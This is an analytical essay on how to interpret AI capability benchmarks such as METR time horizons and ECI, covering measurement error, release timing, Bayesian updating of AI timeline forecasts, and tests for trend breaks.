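A scoring error, like a residual, is easier to judge as a length of time:

days = doubling time × log₂(higher score / lower score)

GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on METR's old tasks and 214 minutes on the new ones, a ratio of 1.55, or 0.63 of a doubling. At 131 days per doubling, changing the tasks raised the measured horizon by as much as about 83 days of progress would. The equivalent is 56 days at METR's estimated doubling time since 2024 (89 days) and 124 days at the long-run doubling time (196 days).

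Here is the same calculation for Opus 4.6, at 131 days per doubling:

| Change to the analysis | Horizon before | Horizon after | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the mistaken penalty | 14.5 hours | 12 hours | 36 days |
| Counting all attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes | 12 hours | 9 hours | 54 days |
| Adjusting for errors in task lengths | 12 hours | 7.6 hours | 85 days |
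| Using private tasks only | 12 hours | 7.2 hours | 97 days |
| Using private tasks and adjusting for errors in task lengths | 12 hours | 5.3 hours | 153 days |

The last row is at the very bottom of METR's published interval, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans about 16 months of progress, and the one for Mythos Preview spans almost a year.

These errors are large enough to determine whether Opus 4.6 was a surprise. Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Anthropic released it only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. At 131 days per doubling, the trend implied a horizon of about seven and a half hours for Opus 4.6. METR's estimate of 12 hours put the model three months ahead of the trend, while the estimate from private tasks puts it almost exactly on the trend. This comparison is rough, because leaving out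 the public tasks also changes Opus 4.5's horizon a little. Even so, it means the case for a leap in time horizon rested largely on five tasks.

Readers of *How to game the METR plot* had raised a similar doubt about Opus 4.5. One judged from its success rates on tasks of different lengths that it was one or two months ahead of expectations, whereas its fitted horizon suggested four and a half. Another noted that its horizon was about twice as long as GPT-5's, although its overall success rate was 75% compared with GPT-5's 70%. The horizon makes small differences in the number of tasks solved look large. That may be justified, since the additional tasks tend to be the hard ones, but it also magnifies mistakes.

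For ECI, the conversion is simpler. The difference in points divided by the yearly gain gives the fraction of a year.

### Whether two models can be compared

Some critics think the intervals on METR's chart are so wide that comparing individual models is pointless. *How to game the METR plot* takes roughly this view of the 2025 results and objects to using 14 tasks to rank models, let alone companies or countries.

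METR staff reply that much of the error is common to all the models. Suppose two models attempt the same 20 long tasks. One solves eight, and the other solves the same eight and six more. Each model's interval is wide, because a different 20 tasks might have been easier or harder. But the second model solves at least as many as the first in any selection from these 20. METR resamples the tasks separately for each model, so two overlapping intervals don't mean the models are tied.

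This reply is right in principle, but it doesn't go very far. METR itself describes the error in comparisons as only "a bit smaller". The horizons that METR published in January 2026 make it possible to see how much the ratio between two models changes when the tasks or the testing software change:

| Models compared | What METR changed | Ratio of horizons before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|
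| o3 and GPT-4o | Testing software | 10 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Testing software | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 | Testing software | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | Tasks | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 and o3 | Tasks | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The order of the models never changed, and a tenfold gap stayed very large, but smaller ratios moved by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6. It therefore seems sensible to assume that any lead under about 1.5 times, or two and a half months, may come from the test itself.

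An error of that size can reverse a conclusion about the pace of progress. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 about three and a half months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Opus 4.5 looked ahead of schedule on the old tasks, where its lead over GPT-5 equaled 140 days of progress, but behind schedule on the new tasks, where the lead equaled 76 days.

Some errors affect only one model or one company, and those don't cancel out when models are compared. Many of the one-to-four-hour tasks in METR's public task descriptions involve hacking contests or machine learning. A company that trains heavily on such problems for commercial reasons will raise its models' time horizon more than their general ability. There are so few tasks in this range that solving one or two more makes a visible difference.

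### When the test runs out of hard tasks

When a model nearly masters a test, its score can show that its ability is above some level, but not how far above. In June 2026 even METR's hardest software tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's ability. METR described the results as consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance and said that a small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic supported this. The results would also have been consistent with a larger advance, so METR's judgment relied heavily on the evidence from Anthropic.

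METR relied on the company even more for the next model. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Its judgement that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 rested on one main test, a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on further information from Anthropic.

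These assessments are no more certain than a horizon of "5.3 to 66 hours", though they can look more certain because they don't come with a numerical interval. They also depend on what a company chooses to share, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries before METR approved the final text. Still, a company's results on hundreds of benchmarks may be more informative than results on five long tasks.

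### The model a company chooses to release

Even a perfect test would measure only the model a company chose to release, which may not be the best one it could have made.

Companies often make smaller models because they are cheaper to run, and comparing one with a larger predecessor can make progress look slower than it is. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, for which METR measured horizons of 86 and 75 minutes on its old tasks. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, with a horizon of 122 minutes. This was only 7% longer than the horizon of Opus 4.1, the larger model it had released in August, so progress seemed to have almost stopped. But it was 63% longer than Sonnet 4's horizon four months earlier, a gain only a little below the trend at the time. A reader can usually avoid this mistake by looking at the price. If a new model costs much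 less than the company's best existing one, its proper predecessor is the last model sold at a similar price.

Version numbers are a poor guide to the size of an advance. On METR's revised tasks, the step from o3 to GPT-5 was 0.8 of a doubling, though OpenAI gave the new model a new whole number. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was about one and a quarter doublings on METR's headline figures, though Anthropic raised the number by only 0.1. People who go by version numbers will tend to overestimate whole-number releases and underestimate decimal ones.

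Frequent releases make each step look small. Opus 4.1 came out less than three months after Opus 4 and was 0.4 of a doubling better, well within the error of either score. Opus 4.5 followed in November, six months after Opus 4, and was 1.7 doublings better than it. Anyone who compared each model only with the one before it could have found every release between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 unimpressive. Comparing a new model with the best one from a year earlier makes this much less likely.

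Companies also restrict access to some of their models. Anthropic releases its strongest models in pairs, with Mythos for selected customers and Fable for everyone else. A reader who follows only the public models will underestimate the frontier. But comparing a new Mythos with an older Fable, as METR did with Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.1, mixes the difference between releases with the difference between product lines, so readers can't attribute the whole gap to progress since the last release.

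The difference between restricted and public models may be small when they date from the same time. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) examined METR's chart of Anthropic's models, which uses the company's in-house version of ECI. Two restricted or internal models on the chart share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes each pair to be versions of the same underlying model. METR confirms that one of the restricted or internal models is an early version of Mythos 5.2. The gaps within the pairs are 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the chart's pace of 29 points a year. That is far less than the error in a typical time horizon estimate, though a model that is only slightly better in general could still be much more dangerous in one area, such as hacking.

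Release dates can also mislead. Trend lines generally use the day a company releases a model, but the model may have existed for months by then. METR recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026 and published them on 9 November. In those 47 days, a frontier doubling every 131 days would advance by 28%. If every company waited equally long, the delay would move the whole line to the right without changing its slope. But if one company starts to wait longer, its next model looks weak for its date, and if it then shortens the wait, the following model looks like an unusually large advance.

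The tested version isn't always the one on sale. METR's entry for Mythos Preview refers to an early version of the model. Since a time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, the first reactions to a launch often rely on benchmarks the company chose and ran itself.

### Gaps that come from policy

Until recently, a long gap between a leading company's releases was at least weak evidence that it was having trouble improving its models, but that inference is now less reliable. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models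 until it has better filters against misuse. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and the company's smaller-scale research continues.

During the release pause, a chart of publicly available models may show no progress from Anthropic, even if the company's internal models keep improving. The next public model may then seem to be a leap even if it is on trend. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, a model released after a six-month gap would be expected to have 2.6 times the horizon of its predecessor.

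The delay to pretraining is different because it postpones real progress at the company. Its effect will appear only when the delayed model is ready. If six weeks of delay meant six weeks of lost progress, the model's horizon would be about 20% shorter than it would otherwise have been on the same date. METR's tests can't reliably detect a difference that small.

Outsiders can't assume that a company pausing its releases has a strong model, because a company whose latest training run went badly might also find it convenient to talk about safety. Anthropic's announcement came three weeks after METR published its favourable judgement of Mythos 5.2, which makes a bad training run a less likely explanation in this case. For later pauses, the best evidence will be outside assessments of unreleased models and whether rival companies keep to the trend.

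### A checklist for reading a launch

1. Find the right predecessor, which is the company's last model of similar size and price. Then compare the new model with the best one from any company a year earlier.
2. Work out what the trend implies before looking at the score. At 131 days per doubling, a gap of ten weeks should lengthen the horizon by about 45%, and a gap of six months should multiply it by 2.6.
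3. Check who ran the test, which version of the model they used, and whether selected customers have a stronger one.
4. Look for the number of tasks near the model's limit. On METR's January 2026 collection, treat any horizon above 16 hours as a lower limit.
5. Convert the surprise into days. If it comes to less than about two and a half months, wait for a different test to confirm it.
6. If an expected release hasn't appeared, check whether the company has announced a delay or a restriction before concluding that progress has slowed.

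## How far one release should move a forecast

When a new model falls far from the trend line, a forecaster has to decide how much of the gap is ordinary scatter and how much is a real change in the pace of progress. The right adjustment is usually smaller than it seems on launch day. This section uses an invented series of releases to show why, first by refitting the trend line and then by comparing explanations with Bayes' rule.

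### Adding one score to a long record

Suppose ten models came out three months apart, and all ten lie exactly on a line with a doubling time of 131 days, METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2023. That is 2.79 doublings a year, or about 0.7 per quarter. The line predicts a horizon of 16 hours for the eleventh model, but it reaches 8, one doubling below the line.

An ordinary least-squares fit picks the line with the smallest total of squared residuals. Adding the eleventh model lowers the fitted pace from 2.79 to 2.60 doublings a year, so the doubling time becomes about 140 days. For n evenly spaced models, of which only the last is off the line, by r doublings, the slope changes by

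6r / (n(n + 1)) doublings per release interval

Here r is −1 and n is 11, which gives −6/132, or about −0.18 doublings a year. The influence of the newest model shrinks quickly as the record gets longer:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time after the weak release |
|---|---|
| 2 | None, because the line slopes downwards |
| 3 | 464 days |
| 6 | 165 days |
| 11 | 140 days |
| 21 | 133 days |

A line through only the last two models falls from 9.9 hours to 8, as if AI were getting worse. Anyone who judges progress by comparing a new model with the one before it is relying on the same kind of two-point trend.

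A line through two releases can also make progress look much too fast. The forum post *We need Git for AI Timelines* (April 2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes with a guess of 180 to 240 minutes for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced. This gives a doubling time of 34 to 45 days. METR later measured 186 minutes, so the guess was reasonable. But the shortest doubling time METR had estimated from its January data, for the models since 2024, was 89 days.

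What happens to the forecast date depends on how the forecaster interprets the weak score. These are the times until the trend reaches a horizon of one working month (167 hours), counted from the eleventh release:

| Interpretation | Time to 167 hours |
|---|---|
| Ignore the weak release | 15 months |
| Refit the line to all eleven models | 17 months |
| Start from 8 hours and keep the old pace | 19 months |
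| Start from 8 hours and halve the pace | 38 months |

The first three differ by about four months. The date moves by years only if the pace has halved, so most of the disagreement after a bad launch should be about how likely that is.

Refitting can't settle whether the pace has changed, because a straight line assumes it never does. If progress had slowed after the tenth model, the fitted line would take years to show it. The forecaster needs a way to compare a steady pace with a changed one.

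### Comparing two explanations

Bayes' rule provides one. The forecaster starts with the odds of one explanation against another and multiplies them by how much better it predicted the new evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(score if the pace halved) / P(score if the pace is unchanged)

Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace has halved since the last release and an 80% chance that it hasn't changed, so the starting odds of a halving are 1 to 4. If the pace is unchanged, the eleventh model should be on the line. If it has halved, the past quarter brought 0.35 of a doubling instead of 0.7, so the model should be about 0.35 of a doubling below the line.

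Real releases scatter around whatever value the trend implies. If the scatter follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the ratio on the right of the formula is

exp[(r² − (r + 0.35)²) / (2s²)]

With r = −1, the numerator is 1 − 0.65², or about 0.58. If releases typically scatter by half a doubling (s = 0.5), the ratio is 3.2, and the probability that the pace has halved rises from 20% to about 44%. If they scatter by 0.8 of a doubling, the ratio is 1.6 and the probability rises to about 28%. So two people who agree on the score, the trend and the prior can still disagree about whether the launch was important if they assume different amounts of scatter.

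How far one release should move a forecast depends on how widely releases scatter around the trend line, because the scatter determines how often such a miss would happen even at a steady pace. At that pace, a model would land a doubling or more below the line about 2% of the time if the scatter were 0.5 doublings, and about 11% of the time if it were 0.8. Someone who believed the scatter was only 0.3 would conclude from this one model that the pace had probably halved (86%).

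Even with a scatter of 0.5, "no change" remains slightly more likely. A slowdown that began three months ago would have produced a shortfall of only 0.35 doublings so far, which is smaller than the usual scatter. After a year at half pace, the expected shortfall would be 1.4 doublings, which is much easier to see.

### How much scatter to assume

METR's revision of its tasks gives a rough idea of how much scatter comes from measurement alone. For seven models, METR lists horizons on both the old and new tasks. The typical change (root mean square) was 0.6 of a doubling. Some of this came from a systematic difference in how the revision shifted older and newer models, so 0.6 probably overstates the random part. But it leaves out the scatter that companies add by choosing how large a model to release and when.

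A scatter between 0.5 and 0.8 therefore seems reasonable for time horizons, and 0.3 looks too low. Forecasters can also measure the scatter in past residuals, but they should include flagship models that disappointed. A chart of record-setting models leaves them out, which makes releases look more regular than they are.

Because the assumed scatter matters so much, forecasters should choose it before the launch. Afterwards, it is too easy for someone who always expected a slowdown to decide that releases are usually regular, or for someone who didn't to remember how noisy the tests are. The forecaster in the example could write down this table in advance:

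| Eleventh model's score | Probability of a halved pace, scatter 0.5 | Probability of a halved pace, scatter 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One doubling above the line | 5% | 12% |
| Half a doubling above | 9% | 15% |
| On the line | 16% | 19% |
| Half a doubling below | 28% | 23% |
| One doubling below | 44% | 28% |

Few forecasters publish anything this explicit, but some come close. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours for Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026. Readers could therefore tell in advance which results would count as surprising. In early March, with ten months left and after METR's result for Opus 4.6, Cotra could say publicly that the forecast already looked much too conservative.

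A forecast of scores doesn't show what the forecaster would conclude from them, however. METR (2025) studied this in a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters. They showed 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) several hypothetical results from tests of how well AI can do AI research. The participants predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would be affected, if each result came true. Collecting such answers before anyone has a real result to defend shows where people disagree about what a test result would mean.

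Predictions about a distant goal need intermediate checks too. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for committing to a prediction, but says it would have been better if Anthropic had defined it more precisely and added predictions for the period before powerful AI arrives. Without those interim predictions, no release before the deadline could clearly count against the forecast.

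### Conservation of expected evidence

The table also illustrates a rule called conservation of expected evidence. Before seeing a result, a forecaster should expect the average of the possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, to equal the present one. For a claim H and a result E that may or may not happen:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

Suppose the forecaster in the example assumes a scatter of 0.5 and will learn only whether the eleventh model is above or below the line. There is a 55% chance that it is below, which would raise the probability of a halved pace to 27%, and a 45% chance that it is above, which would lower the probability to 11%. The average of the two results, weighted by their chances, is 20%, the probability the forecaster started with.

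If a strong release would have shortened someone's forecast, a weak one must lengthen it. People break this rule when they treat every impressive model as a sign of what is coming and every dull one as a quirk of the company that made it, so their forecasts can only get shorter. Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they treat each disappointment as proof that progress is ending and each advance as just a company training its model to do well on tests.

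The adjustment after a leap and the adjustment after an ordinary launch don't have to be equally large. Suppose a forecaster thinks a launch has a 10% chance of being a leap that would bring the expected date of some ability forward by two years. If the leap doesn't happen, the expected date should move back by only about 2.7 months, since 0.9 × 2.7 months balances 0.1 × 24 months. This holds for the mean of the forecaster's dates, but not necessarily the median. A large change after a leap and a barely visible one after an ordinary launch therefore don't show that a forecaster is biased, but the forecaster does have to make the small changes.

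A release exactly on trend is also evidence, since it counts against both faster and slower alternatives. Suppose the forecaster gives 60% to an unchanged pace, 20% to a halved one and 20% to a doubled one. With a scatter of 0.5 doublings, an on-trend release raises the probability of an unchanged pace to 72% and lowers the halved pace to 19% and the doubled pace to 9%. The doubled pace loses more because it would have put the model 0.7 of a doubling above the trend line, while a halved pace would have put it only 0.35 below. On-trend releases get little attention, but several in a row can make both alternatives much less likely.

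More data should also make a forecaster more certain on average, though not every time. The AI Futures Project said it expects the same of its own forecast, and that another year of evidence could easily leave it less certain. If progress seemed slower, the likely dates would move to later years, when computing power and research staff grow more slowly, and would spread over a longer period.

### One forecaster's changes of mind

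Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has published a series of estimates for full AI research automation, when AI systems can do all the work of developing better AI systems. His estimates illustrate these principles.

| When | Probability by the start of 2029 |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About 25% |
| August 2025, after GPT-5 | About 15% |
| April 2026 | Just under 30% |

In early 2025, Greenblatt thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress that year, because companies could greatly expand reinforcement learning. On that view, the best models might have had a time horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Several companies had expanded reinforcement learning and completed much larger training runs, but no very large jump had followed.

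Greenblatt also worked backwards from 2029. Full automation by then would probably require a model that could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028, which Greenblatt now considered only about 25% likely. Meeting that date would require an average doubling time of 96 days, and Greenblatt expected about 170. Even after reaching that level, AI would probably need well over a year to automate research engineering, and then another three to 18 months to automate the rest of AI research.

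The same evidence also made it less likely that AI had begun to level off soon after GPT-4, because progress in 2025 was on or slightly above the long-run trend. Greenblatt's probability for automation by the start of 2033 therefore fell only from 50% to 45%, and the share between 2029 and 2033 rose from 25 percentage points to 30. An on-trend year should have this effect on someone who had thought a much faster year was a serious possibility.

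A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked whether the revision leaned too heavily on a single model. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model it could, put pressure on Anthropic's prices, or avoid alarming the public while it worked on something better. Greenblatt replied that most of the change didn't come from GPT-5. He said the launch was an occasion to write up a year's worth of evidence, and that a title mentioning 2025 first might have been more accurate.

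The reply is convincing because most of the reasons in the post concern the whole year. The reader still had a good point about GPT-5 itself. If OpenAI would have released a small, cheap model whether or not it had a better one, a modest score is about equally likely in both cases, and the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is close to one. The argument is weaker against a whole year of modest results from several companies, because all of them would have to be holding back better models.

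By the following spring, Greenblatt had reversed the revision. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives a probability a bit below 30%, with a footnote specifying perhaps 26% for full automation in the strict sense. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both far exceeded Greenblatt's expectations. Greenblatt didn't update much on that alone, because some models are bound to be fairly large jumps, but then Opus 4.6 beat expectations too.

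The invented example supports this reasoning. Suppose a twelfth model is also one doubling below the original line. A steady pace predicts that the model will be on the line, while a halved pace now predicts a shortfall of 0.7 of a doubling, so the second miss favours a slowdown more strongly than the first did:

| Twelfth model's score | Probability of a halved pace, scatter 0.5 | Probability of a halved pace, scatter 0.8 |
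|---|---|---|
| Not yet released | 44% | 28% |
| Back on the old line | 23% | 21% |
| One doubling below it again | 83% | 44% |

If the next model returns to the trend line, the first miss has almost no effect on the forecast, whether it was above or below the line. But this calculation assumes that the two models' errors are independent, which isn't fully true of two Claude models that METR tested on the same few long tasks.

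Greenblatt had other reasons as well. AI systems had completed some programming projects that would take people months or years, and Greenblatt expected a large increase in training compute in 2026. Greenblatt had also underestimated the models' time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. The earlier prediction was that these horizons would be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, and the new estimate was about 20 times. However, the models' judgement was still poor and was improving much more slowly than their other abilities.

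The first revision roughly halved the odds of automation by 2029 and the second roughly doubled them, so both were moderate in terms of odds. Lowering a forecast and then raising it isn't a sign of error. If a forecaster follows Bayes' rule on a yes-or-no question, the squares of all the changes should add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the answer is known, where p is the starting probability. For a starting probability of 25%, that is 0.19. The squares of Greenblatt's two changes add up to between 0.02 and 0.03, so they show no sign of excessive swinging.

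Greenblatt's estimates also moved without any news, which is another reason for caution. In the 2026 post, Greenblatt calls them unstable on reflection and mentions a moderate shift towards later dates in the week before publication, just from thinking more. If an estimate can move several points in a week without news, a change of that size after a launch may have little to do with the launch. Greenblatt still prefers precise numbers and expects to do slightly worse if forced to round to the nearest 5% or 10%.

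### Updating on a schedule

Forecasters can also avoid overreacting to launches by revising their estimates at fixed intervals. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) set out a tentative plan to do this every quarter. It forecasts, among other things, when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

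Most of the reasons concerned the trend. The group had switched to METR's new task collection and added three recent models to its data. Both forecasters had also shortened their estimate of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. But Kokotajlo, impressed by Opus 4.6, also cut the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one.

*We need Git for AI Timelines* argues that this last change accounts for around half of Kokotajlo's 18-month shift, and that being "impressed" is not nearly enough to justify it. The estimate is plausible, since dividing the requirement by three removes 1.6 doublings, or almost nine months at the old doubling time and a little over six at the new one. The change may also count Opus 4.6 twice, because the model had already shortened the forecast through the trend data. It could still be justified if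 the model proved more useful in practice than its horizon suggested, but readers can't check this from the published explanation.

The post also criticizes quarterly updates as too slow. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview five days after the April revision, arguably making part of the revision out of date. The post proposes a public log in which forecasters record each change and the reason for it as they make it, much as programmers record changes to code. Kokotajlo replied that the group could update its website whenever it liked instead of saving up small changes, but he was wary of committing to extra work. A log would make the reasons easier to examine, but forecasters would still need to decide beforehand what to expect from each launch to avoid making too much of it.

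In the next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026), the forecasters treated Mythos Preview more carefully and moved their dates only slightly. Their preferred method now relied on how much AI speeds up programmers' work. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the reported speed-up had risen from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Taken at face value, the gain over working without AI (0.25, then 3) was doubling about every two months. But Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. The forecasters therefore redid the calculation as if the model had come out when the trend would have reached its level, which lengthened the doubling time to about three and a half months. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought it was longer.

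The group made its largest revision of the year in response to an estimate by METR, rather than a model launch. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of help from AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave the revised forecasts on 10 November. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. By November, all the forecasters thought such a researcher would probably arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

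The group calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in the August version of its model. The forecasters then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, which is a way of applying Bayes' rule. The median date in the remaining simulations was February 2027. It moved later when they also required a much smaller speed-up, 1.2 times, in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

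It makes sense that a measured rate moved the forecasts more than any launch had. In the invented example, an AI model one doubling above the trend line would bring the 167-hour date forward by about four months if the pace stayed the same, while a doubled pace would cut the wait from 15 months to 7. The filtering step is less well justified. When an event had less than a 4% chance under a forecasting model, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Filtering the simulations assumes that both are right and that events followed one of the model's less likely paths. But the measurement is uncertain, since METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the forecasters reached no firm conclusion when they looked for flaws in their model.

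Other people changed their forecasts in the same weeks. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the views of many sceptics and several of these revisions, including one by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Most of the revisions respond to the same METR report, so they don't confirm one another. Someone who has already taken the report into account shouldn't revise their forecast again just because others have revised theirs.

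### Panels that move slowly

Large panels of forecasters change their views much less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers an April and May 2026 survey, part of a regular series, of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Respondents rated AI's impact on society by 2040, a question first asked in summer 2025, on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of those who answered both times stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

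The panel's dates for advanced AI are also far later than those of the AI Futures Project. The institute asked when most panellists would agree that AI could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median answer was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. This milestone is stricter than automating AI research, so the forecasts aren't directly comparable, but that difference probably doesn't explain a two-decade gap.

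Forecasters may be right to update slowly. AI's effect on society in 2040 depends on much besides the strength of this year's models, so one release should hardly change a forecast of it. But the panel also made a short-term forecast that is easier to check. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest measured 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

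On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. That was above the public's forecast and within about 10% of the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours, with more than seven months of the year remaining. At 131 days per doubling, the gap between Mythos Preview and the experts' forecast is about 17 days of progress.

The panellists expected a much slower pace than the recent trend. A rise in the time horizon from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and the end of December implies a doubling time of about 216 days, close to METR's long-run figure of 196. At the recent pace of one doubling every 131 days, the horizon would have reached 5.8 hours. Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April, nearly two weeks before the survey opened, so the panellists could have known that a much stronger model existed, though not how it would score on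 METR's tasks.

Their longer-range forecast seems to imply even slower progress. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Mythos Preview's score is less than one and a half doublings short of 8 hours, a gap that would close in about six months at the pace of one doubling every 131 days. Some panellists may have doubted that METR would have a test able to measure an 8-hour horizon. Unless that explains the experts' forecasts, they make sense only if progress was about to slow sharply, which nothing in the trend up to that point suggested.

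The comparison with Mythos Preview is somewhat uncertain. The 80% horizon is sensitive to the curve METR fits, and METR added no newer models to its chart over the following months, so the year-end result may never be available on the same scale. METR also tested an early version of the model. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the version Anthropic launched was substantially better at some hacking tasks, and suggests there may be a similar gap in software engineering. If so, the launched model may have passed the experts' year-end median before they began the survey.

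## Telling a one-off jump from a lasting change of pace

When a model lands well off the trend line, its score doesn't show why. If the model is an outlier, the next one will be back on the line. If there was a one-off jump, later models will follow a parallel line, higher or lower than the old one. If the pace has changed, later models will move further and further from the old line.

The invented series of quarterly releases, with a doubling time of 131 days, shows what each explanation predicts. These are distances from the old line, in doublings:

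| Release after the change | Outlier | Downward jump | Halved pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.35 |
| Second | 0 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Third | 0 | −0.70 | −1.04 |
| Fourth | 0 | −0.70 | −1.39 |

In a forecast, a one-off drop of 0.70 doublings delays every later milestone by three months, while a lasting halving of the pace doubles the remaining wait. But the two explanations predict the same score for the second release, and their predictions for the third differ by only a third of a doubling, which is less than the usual scatter.

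It was hard to tell whether Anthropic's releases in April 2026 showed a one-off jump or a lasting change of pace. The company put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier trend line on its own version of ECI. Nine days later it announced Opus 4.7, which was only 1.0 point above the line. If both models belong to one series, Mythos Preview looks like an outlier. But Mythos is a separate series, so Mythos Preview could also have been the first point on a higher parallel trend line, or on a steeper one. Scores from later models would be needed to tell which of these is right.

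### How long detection takes

Suppose the pace halves just after the tenth model, and each later model lands exactly where the halved pace predicts. As before, the forecaster starts with a 20% probability that the pace has halved. The third column shows how often a single release would fall at least that far below the line if the pace had not changed and the scatter were 0.5 doublings.

| Releases since the change | Gap below the old line | Chance at the old pace | Probability of a halved pace, scatter 0.5 | Probability of a halved pace, scatter 0.8 |
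|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 24% | 24% | 22% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 8% | 46% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.04 | 2% | 88% | 49% |
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.3% | Over 99% | 81% |

With a scatter of 0.5, the forecaster needs three or four releases, which takes nine months to a year. With a scatter of 0.8, detection takes at least a year. Real models won't land exactly on the new line, so luck can make detection faster or slower. The table also assumes that the forecaster knows the old line perfectly and when the change would have begun.

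More frequent releases help only modestly, because a one-off jump and a lasting change of pace take time to diverge. If models came out every month and their errors were independent, the forecaster would reach about 90% after seven months instead of nine.

Speed-ups are easier to detect than slowdowns of the same proportion. A doubled pace puts the first model 0.70 doublings above the old line and the second 1.39 above, so two releases raise the probability of a lasting change from 20% to 97%.

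So far the only alternative has been that nothing changed. Ruling out a jump takes longer, because a jump of the right size can imitate the first few points of a changed slope. If each release adds g doublings to the gap and the scatter is s, then after n releases the changed pace explains the scores better than the best-fitting jump by a factor of

exp[g² n(n² − 1) / (24s²)]

With g at 0.35 and s at 0.5, the factor is about 3 after four releases, 11 after five and 70 after six. A forecaster could therefore be nearly certain after a year that something had changed, but need another three to six months to know whether the level or the slope had changed.

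The speed-up of 2024 took more than a year to establish. METR's first report in 2025 had too few data points to do more than raise the possibility. Epoch AI later dated the change to April 2024 on the ECI, where growth became 90% faster, and to October 2024 on the time horizon, where it became 40% faster. Epoch's data included Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, about a year and a half after the earlier date. Even then, the two measures differed by six months on the date of the change and by about a factor of two on its size.

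### Tests for a break

Statisticians have formal tests for this problem. A break test fits one line to the whole series, then separate lines to the data before and after some date, and measures how much the separate lines reduce the squared residuals. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test compares the improvement with what random scatter would usually produce.

The comparison is simple if the analyst chose the date in advance. If the analyst chose it after looking at the chart, testing only that date greatly overstates the evidence, because random scatter always makes some date look like a turning point.

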